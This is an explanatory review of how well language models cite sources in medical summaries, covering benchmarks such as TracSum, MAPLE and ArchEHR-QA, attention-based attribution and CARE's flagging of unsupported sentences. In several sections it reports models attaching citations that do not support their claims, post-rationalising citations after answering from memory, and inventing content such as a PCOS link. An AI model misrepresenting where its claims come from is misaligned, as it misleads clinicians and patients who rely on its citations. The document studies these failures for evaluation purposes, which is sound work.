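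A very poor summary can still get a high citation score. In one experiment, the researchers gave GLM-4, another large model, only the sentences that a search had retrieved from each government report. Its citation F1 was 91.1, the highest of any method they tried on this task, but its correctness was 29.0, compared with 65.9 when it read the full report and wrote without citations. Correctness was probably low because the search missed most of what the summary should have covered. The same failure with a patient's record would leave out information that belongs in the summary.

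Adding citations after writing the answer looks better here than it did in ALCE. With GLM-4, the coarse-to-fine method left the answer unchanged and reached a citation F1 of 65.8, about the same as the 65.4 for citing while writing. Unlike in ALCE, the model had written its answer from the document, and a capable model then judged which text supported it. ALCE's post-hoc citations relied on text similarity alone.

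Narrower citations may still be harder for models to get right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four open models cite blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. With single sentences, citation F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.63. Choosing the best block size for each type of task raised it to between 0.58 and 0.73. Scores usually peaked with blocks of four to eight sentences, and answer correctness hardly changed.

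Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because a cited block counts as precise if anything in it is relevant, and a bigger block is more likely to contain something relevant. Wang and colleagues respond that recall, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided, usually gets worse at the largest block sizes. That shows very large blocks are bad, but not how much of the gain from one sentence to four comes from the scoring.

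Their more practical finding is that for claims that draw on a lot of text (8 to 15 cited sentences), models that had to cite sentence by sentence gave about nine separate citations, of which only 30–39% were relevant. A clinician would have to open nine links to find the three relevant ones. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check citations of different sizes, and they call the trade-off an open question.

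### Citation quality in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits concentrate on "deep research" agents, which run many web searches and write a long report. The audits' results vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on *DeepResearch Bench*, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80%, and found that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's deep research mode lacked support in the system's own sources.

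In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81–96% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A reader who only glanced at the source would therefore miss most of the unsupported claims.

As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the same happens with patients' records, citations will be least reliable for the long records that clinicians most need help with. But the finding may not apply to records, because these agents were reading the open web rather than a closed set of documents.

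The absolute figures deserve some caution because another language model judged support and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which could lower a model's score for remarks that were not meant to have a source. Choices like these probably explain much of the disagreement between audits. There is no reliable trend line from the 2023 figure of 51.5% to the present, and newer models have already replaced those tested.

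Small open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, are worse at citing sources. The three open models that Onweller and colleagues tested produced a report with valid citations in only 17–40% of attempts. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports a 5.8% improvement in citation quality over the best earlier training method for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which averaged 50.3% on three datasets.

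### Correct citations and faithful citations

All these scores measure whether the source supports the claim, not whether the model used the source. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that gives the same answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but not faithful. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. They use the term "post-rationalisation" for answering first and finding a source afterwards.

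To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation. They took a short phrase for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the doctored document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words instead of using the content. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the doctored document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

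The higher figures probably exaggerate the problem. A document about large penguins that now ends with "Emperor penguin" might look like reasonable support, and the model might sometimes have cited it without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this kind of test with an added control and other models in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

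A more direct test is to remove parts of the source and see whether the model still makes the statement. ContextCite, a method that *SelfCite* (2025) uses for comparison, removes random combinations of passages to estimate how much each one contributed. Removing one passage at a time would work poorly on a patient's record, because the same diagnosis may appear in 20 notes and the model would still make the statement after one was deleted.

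A clinician who checks a claim mainly needs its citation to be correct. If the laboratory report gives a creatinine of 140 on 3 March, the clinician can accept that figure whether or not the model used the report to produce it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model actually used the source it cites, matters more for the claims that nobody checks. A clinician who tests three citations and trusts the other twenty is assuming that the model used the record throughout. If the model relied partly on its training data instead, it may have got those three right because they are typical of most patients, and got another wrong where this patient differs.

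Knowing which text the model used would also help when the claim is false. Suppose a summary says that a patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day because the model misread a current medication list that says 2.5 mg. A system that looks for supporting text may find a letter from two years ago, when the dose was 5 mg. The letter's wording matches the claim, so a reader who follows the link is likely to approve the claim. A link to the line that the model misread would show the reader the mistake.

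## Citing sentences of medical abstracts: the TracSum and MAPLE benchmarks

A model is more likely to use the text it cites if it must choose that text before writing. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system that works in this order in *Attribute First, then Generate*. The model picks out short spans from the documents, groups the spans that belong together, and writes one sentence from each group, with those spans as its citations. TracSum and MAPLE, two benchmarks led by Bohao Chu of the University of Duisburg-Essen, made it possible to test this order on abstracts of clinical trials.

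### TracSum: seven summaries of each abstract

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 500 abstracts about melanoma, a skin cancer, for *TracSum*. For each abstract, a system must write seven summaries of about one sentence each, covering the study's aims, intervention, outcomes, participants, medicines (names and doses), duration of treatment and side effects. It must also list the sentences in the abstract that each summary is based on. If the abstract has nothing on a topic, the right answer is "Unknown" with no citations, as for 638 of the 3,500 summaries.

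Mistral Large, a language model, drafted all the reference summaries and citations. A medical student and a language-processing researcher then scored each draft from 1 to 5 for completeness, for conciseness and for how well the citations supported it. Annotators revised a draft if its average score on any of the three was below 3.5, or if the two scores differed by more than two points. They revised 741 drafts (21%), so the other 79% of the reference summaries are unedited model output.

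Some flawed drafts were probably left uncorrected. If one person gave a draft 5 for completeness and the other gave it 3, the average was 4 and the draft was not changed, even though a 3 means some key information is missing. The two scores differed by at least two points about 15% of the time.

To score a system, software splits each summary into single factual statements, and the entailment model TRUE, which ALCE also uses, compares them with the reference. Two of the resulting scores measure completeness and two measure conciseness:

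- Claim recall (completeness) is the share of the reference's statements that the new summary supports.
- Citation recall (completeness) is the share of the reference's cited sentences that the system also cites.
- Claim precision (conciseness) is the share of the new summary's statements that the reference supports.
- Citation precision (conciseness) is the share of the system's cited sentences that the reference also cites.

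For both citation scores, the sentence must also support the new summary. Liu and colleagues used "citation recall" to mean the share of fully supported claims, but the term has a different meaning here. Claim recall improves on ALCE's citation scores because it falls when a summary leaves something out.

### Finding the sentences before writing

Chu and colleagues trained a system called Track-Then-Sum, which uses two copies of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The first copy checks each sentence of the abstract and selects the ones relevant to the topic. The second writes the summary from the selected sentences. In one version, the second copy also receives the whole abstract and is told to use it only as background.

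For comparison, they trained the same model to work in two other ways. One system writes the summary from the whole abstract and then looks for sentences that match it. The other produces the summary and the citations together. They tested all of these on 100 further abstracts:

| Order of work | Claim recall | Claim precision | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences, write from them alone | 67.1% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
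| Find sentences, write with the abstract at hand | 79.8% | 67.2% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Write and cite together | 80.1% | 64.1% | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Write, then find sentences | 81.2% | 58.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

Among the three systems that see the whole abstract, the one that finds the sentences before writing the summary had the highest claim precision, nine points above the one that writes first. Its claim recall was about a point lower. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 700 test summaries the precision gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the recall gap could be.

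The summariser in the write-first system never learned to cite, so its text provides a baseline for the effect of citations. Training the model to cite as it writes raised claim precision by six points, and making it choose source sentences before writing added another three. This agrees with the *LongCite* result that training with citations can improve the text itself.

Choosing sentences first probably helps because it keeps irrelevant material out. A model that writes about the treatment from the whole abstract has to filter out unrelated details as it writes, and it tends to include too much. If it has already selected two sentences about the treatment, most of that filtering is done before it starts writing.

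But this also means that higher precision may not mean fewer false statements. TracSum compares each statement with the reference summary, not with the abstract, so a true statement on the wrong topic counts as an error. The first version of *MAPLE*, posted under the name PCoA, contains an example. Chu and colleagues had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, summarise the treatment in a trial of GEN0101, an experimental melanoma drug injected into the tumour. When the model wrote the summary before selecting sentences, it gave the doses correctly but added that the drug was safe and well tolerated and had increased the activity of certain immune cells. That summary's F1 score for claims was 36%, compared with 100% when the model selected the sentences first. The longer summary strayed off topic, but it would not have misled a clinician. Since the TracSum experiment didn't count false statements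 separately, it can't show that finding sentences first reduces hallucinations.

The improvement in the text also seems to depend on training. DeepSeek-V3 was prompted without further training, and across the whole PCoA dataset its F1 for cited sentences was 70% when it found them before writing, 67% when it wrote and cited together, and 58% when it found them after writing. Its F1 for claims stayed between 62% and 66% in all three cases. A product that only prompts a large model may therefore get better citations by finding sentences first, without getting a more accurate summary.

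### Why the whole abstract helps

Giving Track-Then-Sum's summariser the whole abstract raised claim recall by almost 13 points and lowered the other scores only slightly. Chu and colleagues suggest that the abstract helped the model interpret abbreviations and technical terms. In their example, 27 patients were assigned to radiation therapy, but the selected sentence uses only the abbreviation "RT". A summariser given only this sentence writes "the RT group", which TRUE fails to match with the reference's "radiation therapy group". An earlier sentence in the abstract spells the term out, so a summariser given the whole abstract writes "radiation therapy (RT)", which TRUE does match.

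The two summaries contain the same facts, though, so the second is clearer to a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation but isn't more complete. When the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge instead of TRUE, it correctly identified "RT" as radiation therapy. Some of the 13 points may therefore come from TRUE's errors on abbreviations. Scoring both versions with GPT-4o would show how many, but the researchers used it only on the version with the abstract. An annotator also scored ten abstracts by hand. The rank correlation with the annotator's scores was 0.61 for TRUE and 0.80 for GPT-4o (1 would mean identical rankings).

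Both summaries in the example also omit which cancer the patients had, because the system didn't select the sentence that names it. Such omissions are the main danger of selecting sentences first. The summariser is allowed to use only facts from the selected sentences, so it has to leave out anything the first step missed, even if it receives the whole text.

Track-Then-Sum's performance also varied a lot by topic. It did worst on outcomes, with an F1 of 54% for claims and 50% for citations. Outcomes are often what a clinician most wants to know, and they are usually spread over several sentences. The system did best on treatment duration (86% and 93%), but the right answer was "Unknown" for 69% of those test cases.

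### MAPLE: citing the exact phrase

A medical student wrote MAPLE's reference summaries, so they don't rely on a model's drafts as TracSum's do. The dataset has 152 abstracts of randomised trials in melanoma and 1,799 summaries on 16 topics. The topics include most of TracSum's, plus the comparison treatment, the method of randomisation, blinding, follow-up and funding. Each summary must include the minimum information set for its topic. A summary of outcomes, for instance, must name what the trial measured and give the value.

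A second annotator repeated the work for 20 abstracts. The two agreed well on which sentences to cite (Cohen's kappa 0.80), but less well on the comparison treatment (0.44), because it is unclear in some trials of drug combinations which arm is the comparator. Two reviewers then rated a sample of 50 abstracts, and the average ratings were above 4.6 out of 5. According to the first version of the paper, these reviewers were psychology undergraduates, so their ratings are weak evidence that the summaries are clinically sound.

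Systems must cite sentences, as in TracSum, and also mark the phrases in those sentences that the summary reflects. Each phrase must be copied word for word, without gaps, from a cited sentence, so software can highlight it in place and the reader doesn't have to trust a model's paraphrase of the evidence.

The current rule accepts a phrase only if it occurs word for word in the source sentence. The GEN0101 abstract describes a "low dose of 30,000 and high dose of 60,000 mNAU", with the unit (mNAU, a measure of the drug's activity) only after the second dose. DeepSeek-V3 gave one of its phrases as "low dose of 30,000 mNAU", which has the right meaning but doesn't occur in the sentence because the model moved the unit. The first version of the benchmark counted overlapping words and gave this phrase a full score. The current rule would reject it, which seems right, since a highlighter couldn't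 find the phrase in the abstract.

A phrase must also pass a second test, which checks that the summary reflects it. At least 80% of the phrase's words must be similar in meaning, as measured by a model, to some run of one to three words in the summary. This allows "given by IV" to match "administered intravenously", but it doesn't establish that the phrase supports the summary. Suppose a summary wrongly says "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" and the system highlights "apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day" in the record. Even if the two numbers don't match, the other five of the six words do, so the phrase passes.

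Chu and colleagues tested eleven models. The best F1 for sentence citations was 90.9%, while F1 for phrases ranged from 66.1% to 84.5%. Larger models improved more at citing than at writing accurate summaries. The paper concludes that locating the exact evidence is now the harder problem. That may be true, but sentences and phrases are also scored differently. A cited sentence counts as precise if it supports any one statement in the summary, while a phrase has to pass both tests. The phrase scores are therefore better for comparing models than for showing how much harder phrases are to cite than sentences.

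### What a citation F1 of 90.9% means

A citation score can measure how closely the cited sentences match those an annotator chose, or whether they support the claims. The two methods can score the same summary very differently. In the GEN0101 abstract, the annotator cited sentence 2, which says that the drug was injected into the tumour, and sentence 4, which gives the two doses. The table below scores three summaries of the treatment. The first two are invented. The third is DeepSeek-V3's off-topic summary, scored on the assumption that each of its extra citations supports one of its extra statements.

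| Summary | Sentences cited | F1 against the annotator's sentences | F1 based on support | MAPLE's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both doses but not the injection into the tumour | 4 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Mentions the injection and the low dose, but gives the high dose as 600,000 | 2, 4 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct, with added results | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 44% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the system cites one of the annotator's two sentences, so its recall against them is 1/2 and its precision is 1/1. The support-based score is perfect because sentence 4 contains both doses, and that method does not detect the missing injection.

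In the second row, the system cites the same sentences as the annotator, so it scores 100% against the annotator's list despite a tenfold error in the dose. Those sentences support only two of the three claims, so recall based on support falls to 2/3. In the third row, only two of the seven citations are on the annotator's list, so precision against that list falls to 2/7, even though every citation supports at least one claim.

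MAPLE bases recall on the annotator's sentences and precision on support. This sensibly avoids penalizing a system for finding good evidence that the annotator didn't list, but it also means that neither recall nor precision falls when the dose is wrong. The 90.9% figure is therefore not the share of claims that at least one cited sentence supports, which MAPLE measures with a separate score.

The rule also helps explain how a model can score higher than the two human annotators, whose sentence choices agreed with an F1 of 84.7%. A model loses no precision for choosing different sentences from the annotator, as long as the sentences it chooses support something.

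### How much the reader has to read

MAPLE measures how much source text a clinician must inspect to verify a claim, as a proxy for the work of checking. In the first version of the dataset, the average abstract has about 393 tokens, mostly words and punctuation marks. A summary cites an average of 1.44 sentences, or about 41 tokens if those sentences are of average length, and its marked phrases total about 11 tokens. Citing sentences therefore cuts the reading by about 90%. Citing only phrases saves another 30 tokens, or perhaps seven or eight seconds at an ordinary reading speed.

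Text length is a poor guide to time, however. Slobodkin and colleagues timed paid annotators as they checked general summaries and answers, with citations either to whole documents or to short spans:

| Text checked | Cited text per sentence, documents | Cited text per sentence, spans | Checking time, documents | Checking time, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 844 tokens | 75 tokens | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
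| Answers to questions | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |

For the answers, the cited text shrank by a factor of 45 but the checking time fell by only about 40%. People probably skim a long document until they find the relevant passage, and comparing it with the claim takes time however short the citation is. The shorter citations also had a cost. The annotators judged 80% of the sentences in the summaries to be fully supported by spans, against 89% with whole documents, often because a missing detail was just outside the span. (For answers, support rose from 88% to 94%.)

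Neither TracSum nor MAPLE timed anyone checking a summary or tested whether links helped people find errors. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) did test this, but its 20 participants were mostly patients, not clinicians. They answered questions about doctors' notes using GPT-4 summaries that contained real hallucinations. For half of the questions, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Participants answered 70% of questions correctly with these links and 12.5% without them (about 28 and 5 out of 40). With summaries that experts had already corrected, they answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

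The effect is large, and saving the reader time can't fully explain it. A typical note had about 300 words, roughly the length of a trial abstract, so participants could have read all of it. The links probably helped because they put the false phrase next to the passage that contradicted it. Clinicians would likely gain less from links, since they can read medical shorthand and would do better than these participants without them. The questions also led participants to the errors, whereas a clinician reading a summary has to decide what to check.

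These results also suggest that the benchmarks can penalise a useful link when a claim is false. A link from "apixaban 5 mg" to a line that reads "2.5 mg" would let the reader see the error, but TracSum and MAPLE's citation precision both credit a cited sentence only if it supports something in the summary. MAPLE's phrase score would accept the link, but only because its similarity test does not detect the difference in dose. To find out which systems help readers catch errors, researchers could plant false claims in the summaries and score whether each one is linked to the sentence that contradicts it.

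## Citing sentences of a patient's notes: ArchEHR-QA and attention-based attribution

A patient's record is much longer and messier than a trial abstract, which has about a dozen sentences and rarely repeats itself. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 500 hospital admissions, which averaged 24.5 notes and 358.5 sentences each. Of these sentences, 19.9% repeated earlier text from the same admission exactly or almost exactly.

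The repeats come from clinicians copying text from one note to the next. A copied sentence can go out of date. "Day 2 of antibiotics" is wrong by the next morning, but a citation to the copy will still seem to support the claim. Copies also complicate scoring, because a system that cites Thursday's copy loses credit if the annotator listed only Tuesday's.

Notes can also conflict because the patient's condition has changed. One patient in the ArchEHR-QA dataset had a bile duct blocked by stones. The notes on the first procedure record that "no sphincterotomy or stone removal was performed", but a few days later the doctors cut open the duct's outlet and removed several stones. A summary could say that the stones were left in place and cite the quoted sentence, which fully supports that claim, but still be wrong about how the treatment ended.

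Abbreviations make it harder for both readers and software to see that a note supports a claim. The same notes give the reason for the second procedure as "LFTs and bilirubin continued an upward trend". Linking this to "no improvement in liver function" requires knowing that LFTs are liver function tests and that rising values are a bad sign. Other claims need support from more than one note. For example, "Her creatinine has doubled since January" needs two laboratory reports.

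### The ArchEHR-QA task

ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, a competition in which research teams use the same data to build systems, in this case to help clinicians answer patients' messages. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first round, which had 20 cases for development and 100 for testing. Each case contains a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it, and an excerpt from hospital notes with numbered sentences. The system must write an answer of at most 75 words that cites those sentences by number.

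The organisers took the questions from public health forums and matched them with de-identified notes from MIMIC, a large hospital database. Annotators labelled each sentence as essential (the answer must cite it), supplementary (it may) or not relevant (it should not). The average test excerpt had 26 sentences, 6.6 of them essential and 5.5 supplementary. The excerpts already contained the right part of the record, so the task leaves out much of the difficulty of searching a complete record and citing from it.

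The main citation score, strict F1, compares the sentences an answer cites with the essential ones. In the bile duct case, sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, and 2 and 8 are supplementary. The organisers' sample answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two of its four citations are essential, so precision is 2/4, and it cites two of the four essential sentences, so recall is also 2/4. Strict F1 is 50%. A lenient version also accepts supplementary sentences, which raises precision to 3/4 and F1 to 60%.

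This score, which the organisers call "factuality", pools the citations from the whole answer without checking any facts or taking into account which claim each citation is attached to. The sample answer states that an antibiotic was not enough to flush out the stones, and cites sentence 3, which says only that the patient should stay on the antibiotic. Citing sentence 1 instead would have raised precision to 2/3, although sentence 1 doesn't mention the antibiotic.

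A second score averages six measures of how closely the answer matches a reference text. The overall score is the mean of this score and strict F1.

### Choosing sentences, citing while writing, or copying

Of the 24 teams that described their systems, 20 chose the relevant sentences before writing the answer from them. The winner, LAMAR, used one language model to invent example cases that showed a second model how to select sentences. It then generated the answer from the selected sentences. The organisers' baseline wrote the answer and its citations in one pass, using a plain prompt to the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) describe a third design, which inserts the chosen sentences into the answer word for word.

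| System | Design | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMAR | Choose sentences, then write | 49.6% | 72.0% | 58.8% | 35.0% |
| KR Labs | Choose sentences, then copy them | 34.3% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| Baseline | Write and cite in one pass | 65.3% | 32.8% | 43.7% | 32.6% |

The baseline cited few sentences, but a larger share of them were essential. The two systems with a separate selection step found at least twice as many of the essential sentences, but also cited many more nonessential ones. The systems used different models and prompts too, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the design.

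Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues (2025), in *SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, provide a closer comparison, since one team built both kinds of system. On the test cases, choosing sentences first gave a strict F1 of 47.2% and a text score of 38.2%, against 47.0% and 34.4% for writing and citing in one pass. The separate selection step therefore improved the answer but not the citations. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the selector combined the outputs of several prompts to Google's Gemini, including some that asked for a cited answer, so it was partly a write-and-cite system itself. The selector had also done much better on the 20 development cases (67.2% against 58.7%), but so few cases can show little.

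Copying sentences word for word from the notes prevents the model from misstating details such as a dose, but the words it adds around them can still make the answer false. In Kovács and colleagues' system, a model chooses the sentences and drafts a template for the answer, which software then fills in. One of their examples answers a question about why a man needed emergency surgery on his aorta. The model's template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", and the software lists three sentences from the notes below it. The first two describe the ruptured aneurysm and the operation. The third says that the wound is healing well, which the model's introduction wrongly presents as a reason for the operation.

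When the copied sentences exceeded the 75-word limit, a model had to shorten them, so exact wording was no longer guaranteed. The shortened answer about the aorta ends with "See also" and the number of the wound sentence, which it cites without making a claim. A clinical tool could allow longer answers, but copied sentences would still contain abbreviations that patients can't read.

The leaderboard depended heavily on the answer key. On a preliminary key, DMIS Lab came first with an overall score of 53.7%. The organisers then reconciled the annotators' labels and began scoring the text against clinicians' answers instead of the notes and questions. LAMAR took first place with 46.9%, and DMIS Lab fell to 19th. DMIS Lab's strict F1 dropped only from 58.6% to 52.8%, but its text score fell from 48.8% to 15.4%, probably because its answers kept close to the wording of the notes. KR Labs' lead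 over the baseline on strict F1 shrank from 18 points with the preliminary key to 1.5 points with the final key.

### The 2026 round

The second round had 167 cases and scored the steps separately, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Teams could interpret the question, identify the evidence, write the answer, or link each sentence of a clinician's finished answer to the notes.

Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tried a fourth design for identifying evidence:

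1. The model (GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2) drafts one or more answers with citations.
2. It rereads the notes with these drafts at hand and marks a sentence as essential only if the drafts would be unsupported without it.
3. It writes the final answer from the marked sentences.

Drafting an answer first is meant to help the model judge which sentences are relevant, but a wrong draft could steer it towards the wrong evidence. The team ran seven versions and kept the sentences that at least four of them marked as essential. This reached a strict F1 of 62.9%, the third-best result, compared with 59.7% for their best single version. The vote clearly helped, but it is less certain that drafting first did, because the versions also differed in other settings.

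Systems scored higher when they only had to link a finished answer to the notes. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the winning system, which relied on prompting. Wizwand's *Evidence Alignment on ArchEHR-QA (test)* (2026) lists its F1 as 81.5%, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 75.9%. A link counts only if it joins the right answer sentence to the right note sentence, so the score now depends on where a citation is placed. But a clinician wrote all the answers, so the task doesn't test how these systems handle a false claim. A system that always cites the closest match could score well and still attach a convincing citation to an invented diagnosis.

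Arvan and colleagues came fifth on this task with an F1 of 79.8%. They ran the model five times and kept a link if it appeared in at least three runs. On the development cases, links that appeared in all five runs were right about 80–90% of the time, compared with 55–70% for links in three runs and 15–20% for links in only one. A tool could also show readers how many runs produced each link, to warn them about weak ones.

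### Reading citations from attention weights

All these systems either ask a model which sentences matter or search for them. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead takes citations from the model's calculations as it writes. Before a language model produces each token, it assigns weights, called attention, to the tokens that came before. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to that step. The model does this many times in parallel, in components called heads, which are arranged in layers.

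Their method, ClinTrace, turns the weights into citations in four steps:

1. For each token that the model writes, the software averages the weights over all heads and layers, which leaves one number for each token of the source.
2. It adds up these numbers within each source sentence.
3. The written token votes for the source sentence with the largest total.
4. The summary sentence cites every source sentence that wins at least a set share of its tokens' votes.

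Suppose a summary sentence has ten tokens, and six vote for source sentence A, three for B and one for C. If the required share is 20%, the summary sentence cites A and B. The vote for C, which may come from a comma or a common word, has no effect. One weakness is that adding up the weights favours long source sentences, because they have more tokens.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on summaries of 1,603 radiology reports and 1,405 text-only conversations between doctors and patients. They used two small open models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training. The table gives the F1 score of each method's citations against reference citations chosen by Claude Opus 4.6.

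| Method | Qwen3, radiology | Qwen3, conversations | HuatuoGPT, radiology | HuatuoGPT, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (ClinTrace) | 92.2% | 88.5% | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| Embedding matching | 34.9% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 38.5% |
| Model names its own sources | 28.5% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 41.9% |
| Random choice | 27.3% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 30.3% |

Embedding matching converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and links the sentences whose numbers are most alike. Attention outscores it by more than 48 points in every column, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Embedding matching did little better than chance, perhaps because it used the models' own input encodings instead of a program designed to compare sentences. Self-citation was also close to chance, whereas the much larger models in ArchEHR-QA reached an F1 of about 80% when asked to link sentences.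 The results show that attention contains good information about sources, but they don't show that it is more accurate than asking a strong model to cite them.

The sources were also short. Bedi and colleagues used a similar set of radiology reports, in which the findings averaged eight sentences, which explains how random choice can score 27%. Nobody has shown that the method works on a record with 358 sentences, many of them copies.

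The method requires the model's internal weights. A hospital running an open model has them, but companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide them.

### A score for doubtful sentences

The software also uses the same weights to compute a groundedness score. For each written token, it takes the total weight of the source sentence that received the token's vote, then combines these totals over the summary sentence, using the average for HuatuoGPT and the maximum for Qwen3. A low score means that the model's attention was spread thinly over the source, which may indicate fabricated content.

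In one conversation, a patient reports weight gain and confirms infertility and warts. The doctor looks at a photograph and diagnoses acanthosis nigricans, a darkening of the skin. Qwen3's summary adds that it is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), "which may explain infertility". Nobody in the conversation mentioned PCOS. The association is real, so the sentence sounds like something a doctor would say, and a clinician might order hormone tests because of it. Searching for a similar source sentence could make matters worse by linking the claim to the patient's confirmation of infertility.

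The invented sentence had the lowest groundedness score in the summary, 0.016. The first sentence, which correctly reported the weight gain and infertility, scored 0.027. But the invented sentence was also the last one, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that scores tend to fall as a summary goes on. In one of their radiology examples, a correct final sentence about the heart scored 0.022, the same as the sentence before it, which wrongly merged two findings. The bare heading "IMPRESSION:" scored highest. A fair test would compare sentences in the same position, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

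Over all summaries, the attention score separated faithful from unfaithful sentences much better for HuatuoGPT (AUROC 0.77) than for Qwen3 (0.59), the model that wrote the PCOS example. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues credit HuatuoGPT's medical training, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that. A small, freely available sentence-matching program did about as well for HuatuoGPT (0.76) and better for Qwen3 (0.70). Attention therefore has no clear advantage for finding doubtful sentences, which is a separate task from finding sources.

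Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest scores raised the faithful share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. These figures imply that about 82% of the withheld sentences were unfaithful, so a flag was usually right. They also imply that the flags caught only about 43% of the unfaithful sentences. (The Claude judge sometimes counted headings as unsupported, so some of these errors were harmless.)

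Good citations did not guarantee faithful sentences either. Of HuatuoGPT's sentences with exactly the right citations, 63% were faithful, compared with 42% of its other sentences. Even so, a reader who follows a citation to the text the model misinterpreted can spot the error.

### CARE: a guarantee on missed errors

A hospital that uses a groundedness score to trigger warnings still needs a way to set the threshold. CARE, a system built by Bedi and colleagues, sets it to limit how often errors go unflagged. GPT-5-mini rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and CARE flags the sentence if the average is at or below the threshold λ.

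To set λ, the researchers take n summaries in which a stronger model, GPT-5, has already marked the unsupported sentences. For each possible λ, they count the summaries m in which at least one unsupported sentence would escape. They choose the smallest λ for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk they are willing to accept. With 350 summaries and α = 15%, m can be at most 51, since 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%. The added 1 stands for the next, unseen summary, as if it too had an error that escaped. If new summaries resemble the old ones, then on average at most 15% of them will contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.

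Across five kinds of medical summary, CARE missed at least one unsupported sentence in 5.7–12.8% of summaries. It flagged 8–24% of the sentences and caught 83–95% of the unsupported ones, but the published rates imply that only about 22–49% of its flags were right. The guarantee applies to errors as GPT-5 defines them, not as a doctor would. But when two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents, CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported, which suggests that it also finds errors that matter to clinicians.

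The guarantee holds even with a poor rating model, because CARE then flags more sentences. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small local model, it had to flag every sentence on both datasets tested. A hospital could apply the same procedure to ClinTrace's groundedness score, but with a signal as weak as Qwen3's, it would probably flag most of the summary.

CARE also looks for omissions, which citations do not do. It highlights source sentences that seem important and that the summary may not cover. A separate procedure sets thresholds for importance and coverage so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of omissions left unhighlighted is at most 15%. This works reasonably well for short sources. For the hospital admissions, however, CARE highlighted 236 of about 359 sentences, so a clinician would have to read two-thirds of the record and would gain little from the summary. It still left at least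 one omission unhighlighted in 94% of cases.

### Flags or links

Flags probably save more work than links when a reader is checking for unsupported claims. CARE's summaries of hospital admissions had about 36 sentences, three of them unsupported. Slobodkin and colleagues found that annotators took 22 seconds to check a summary sentence with a short citation. At that pace, checking all 36 sentences would take 13 minutes. Checking only the eight that CARE flagged would take three minutes and cover nearly all the unsupported ones on average. The real saving may be smaller, since a reader can spend a long time looking for evidence that doesn't exist.

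Unlike links, flags can also alert readers to errors that look plausible. Qazi and colleagues' test of traffic lights suggests that physicians can use such warnings.

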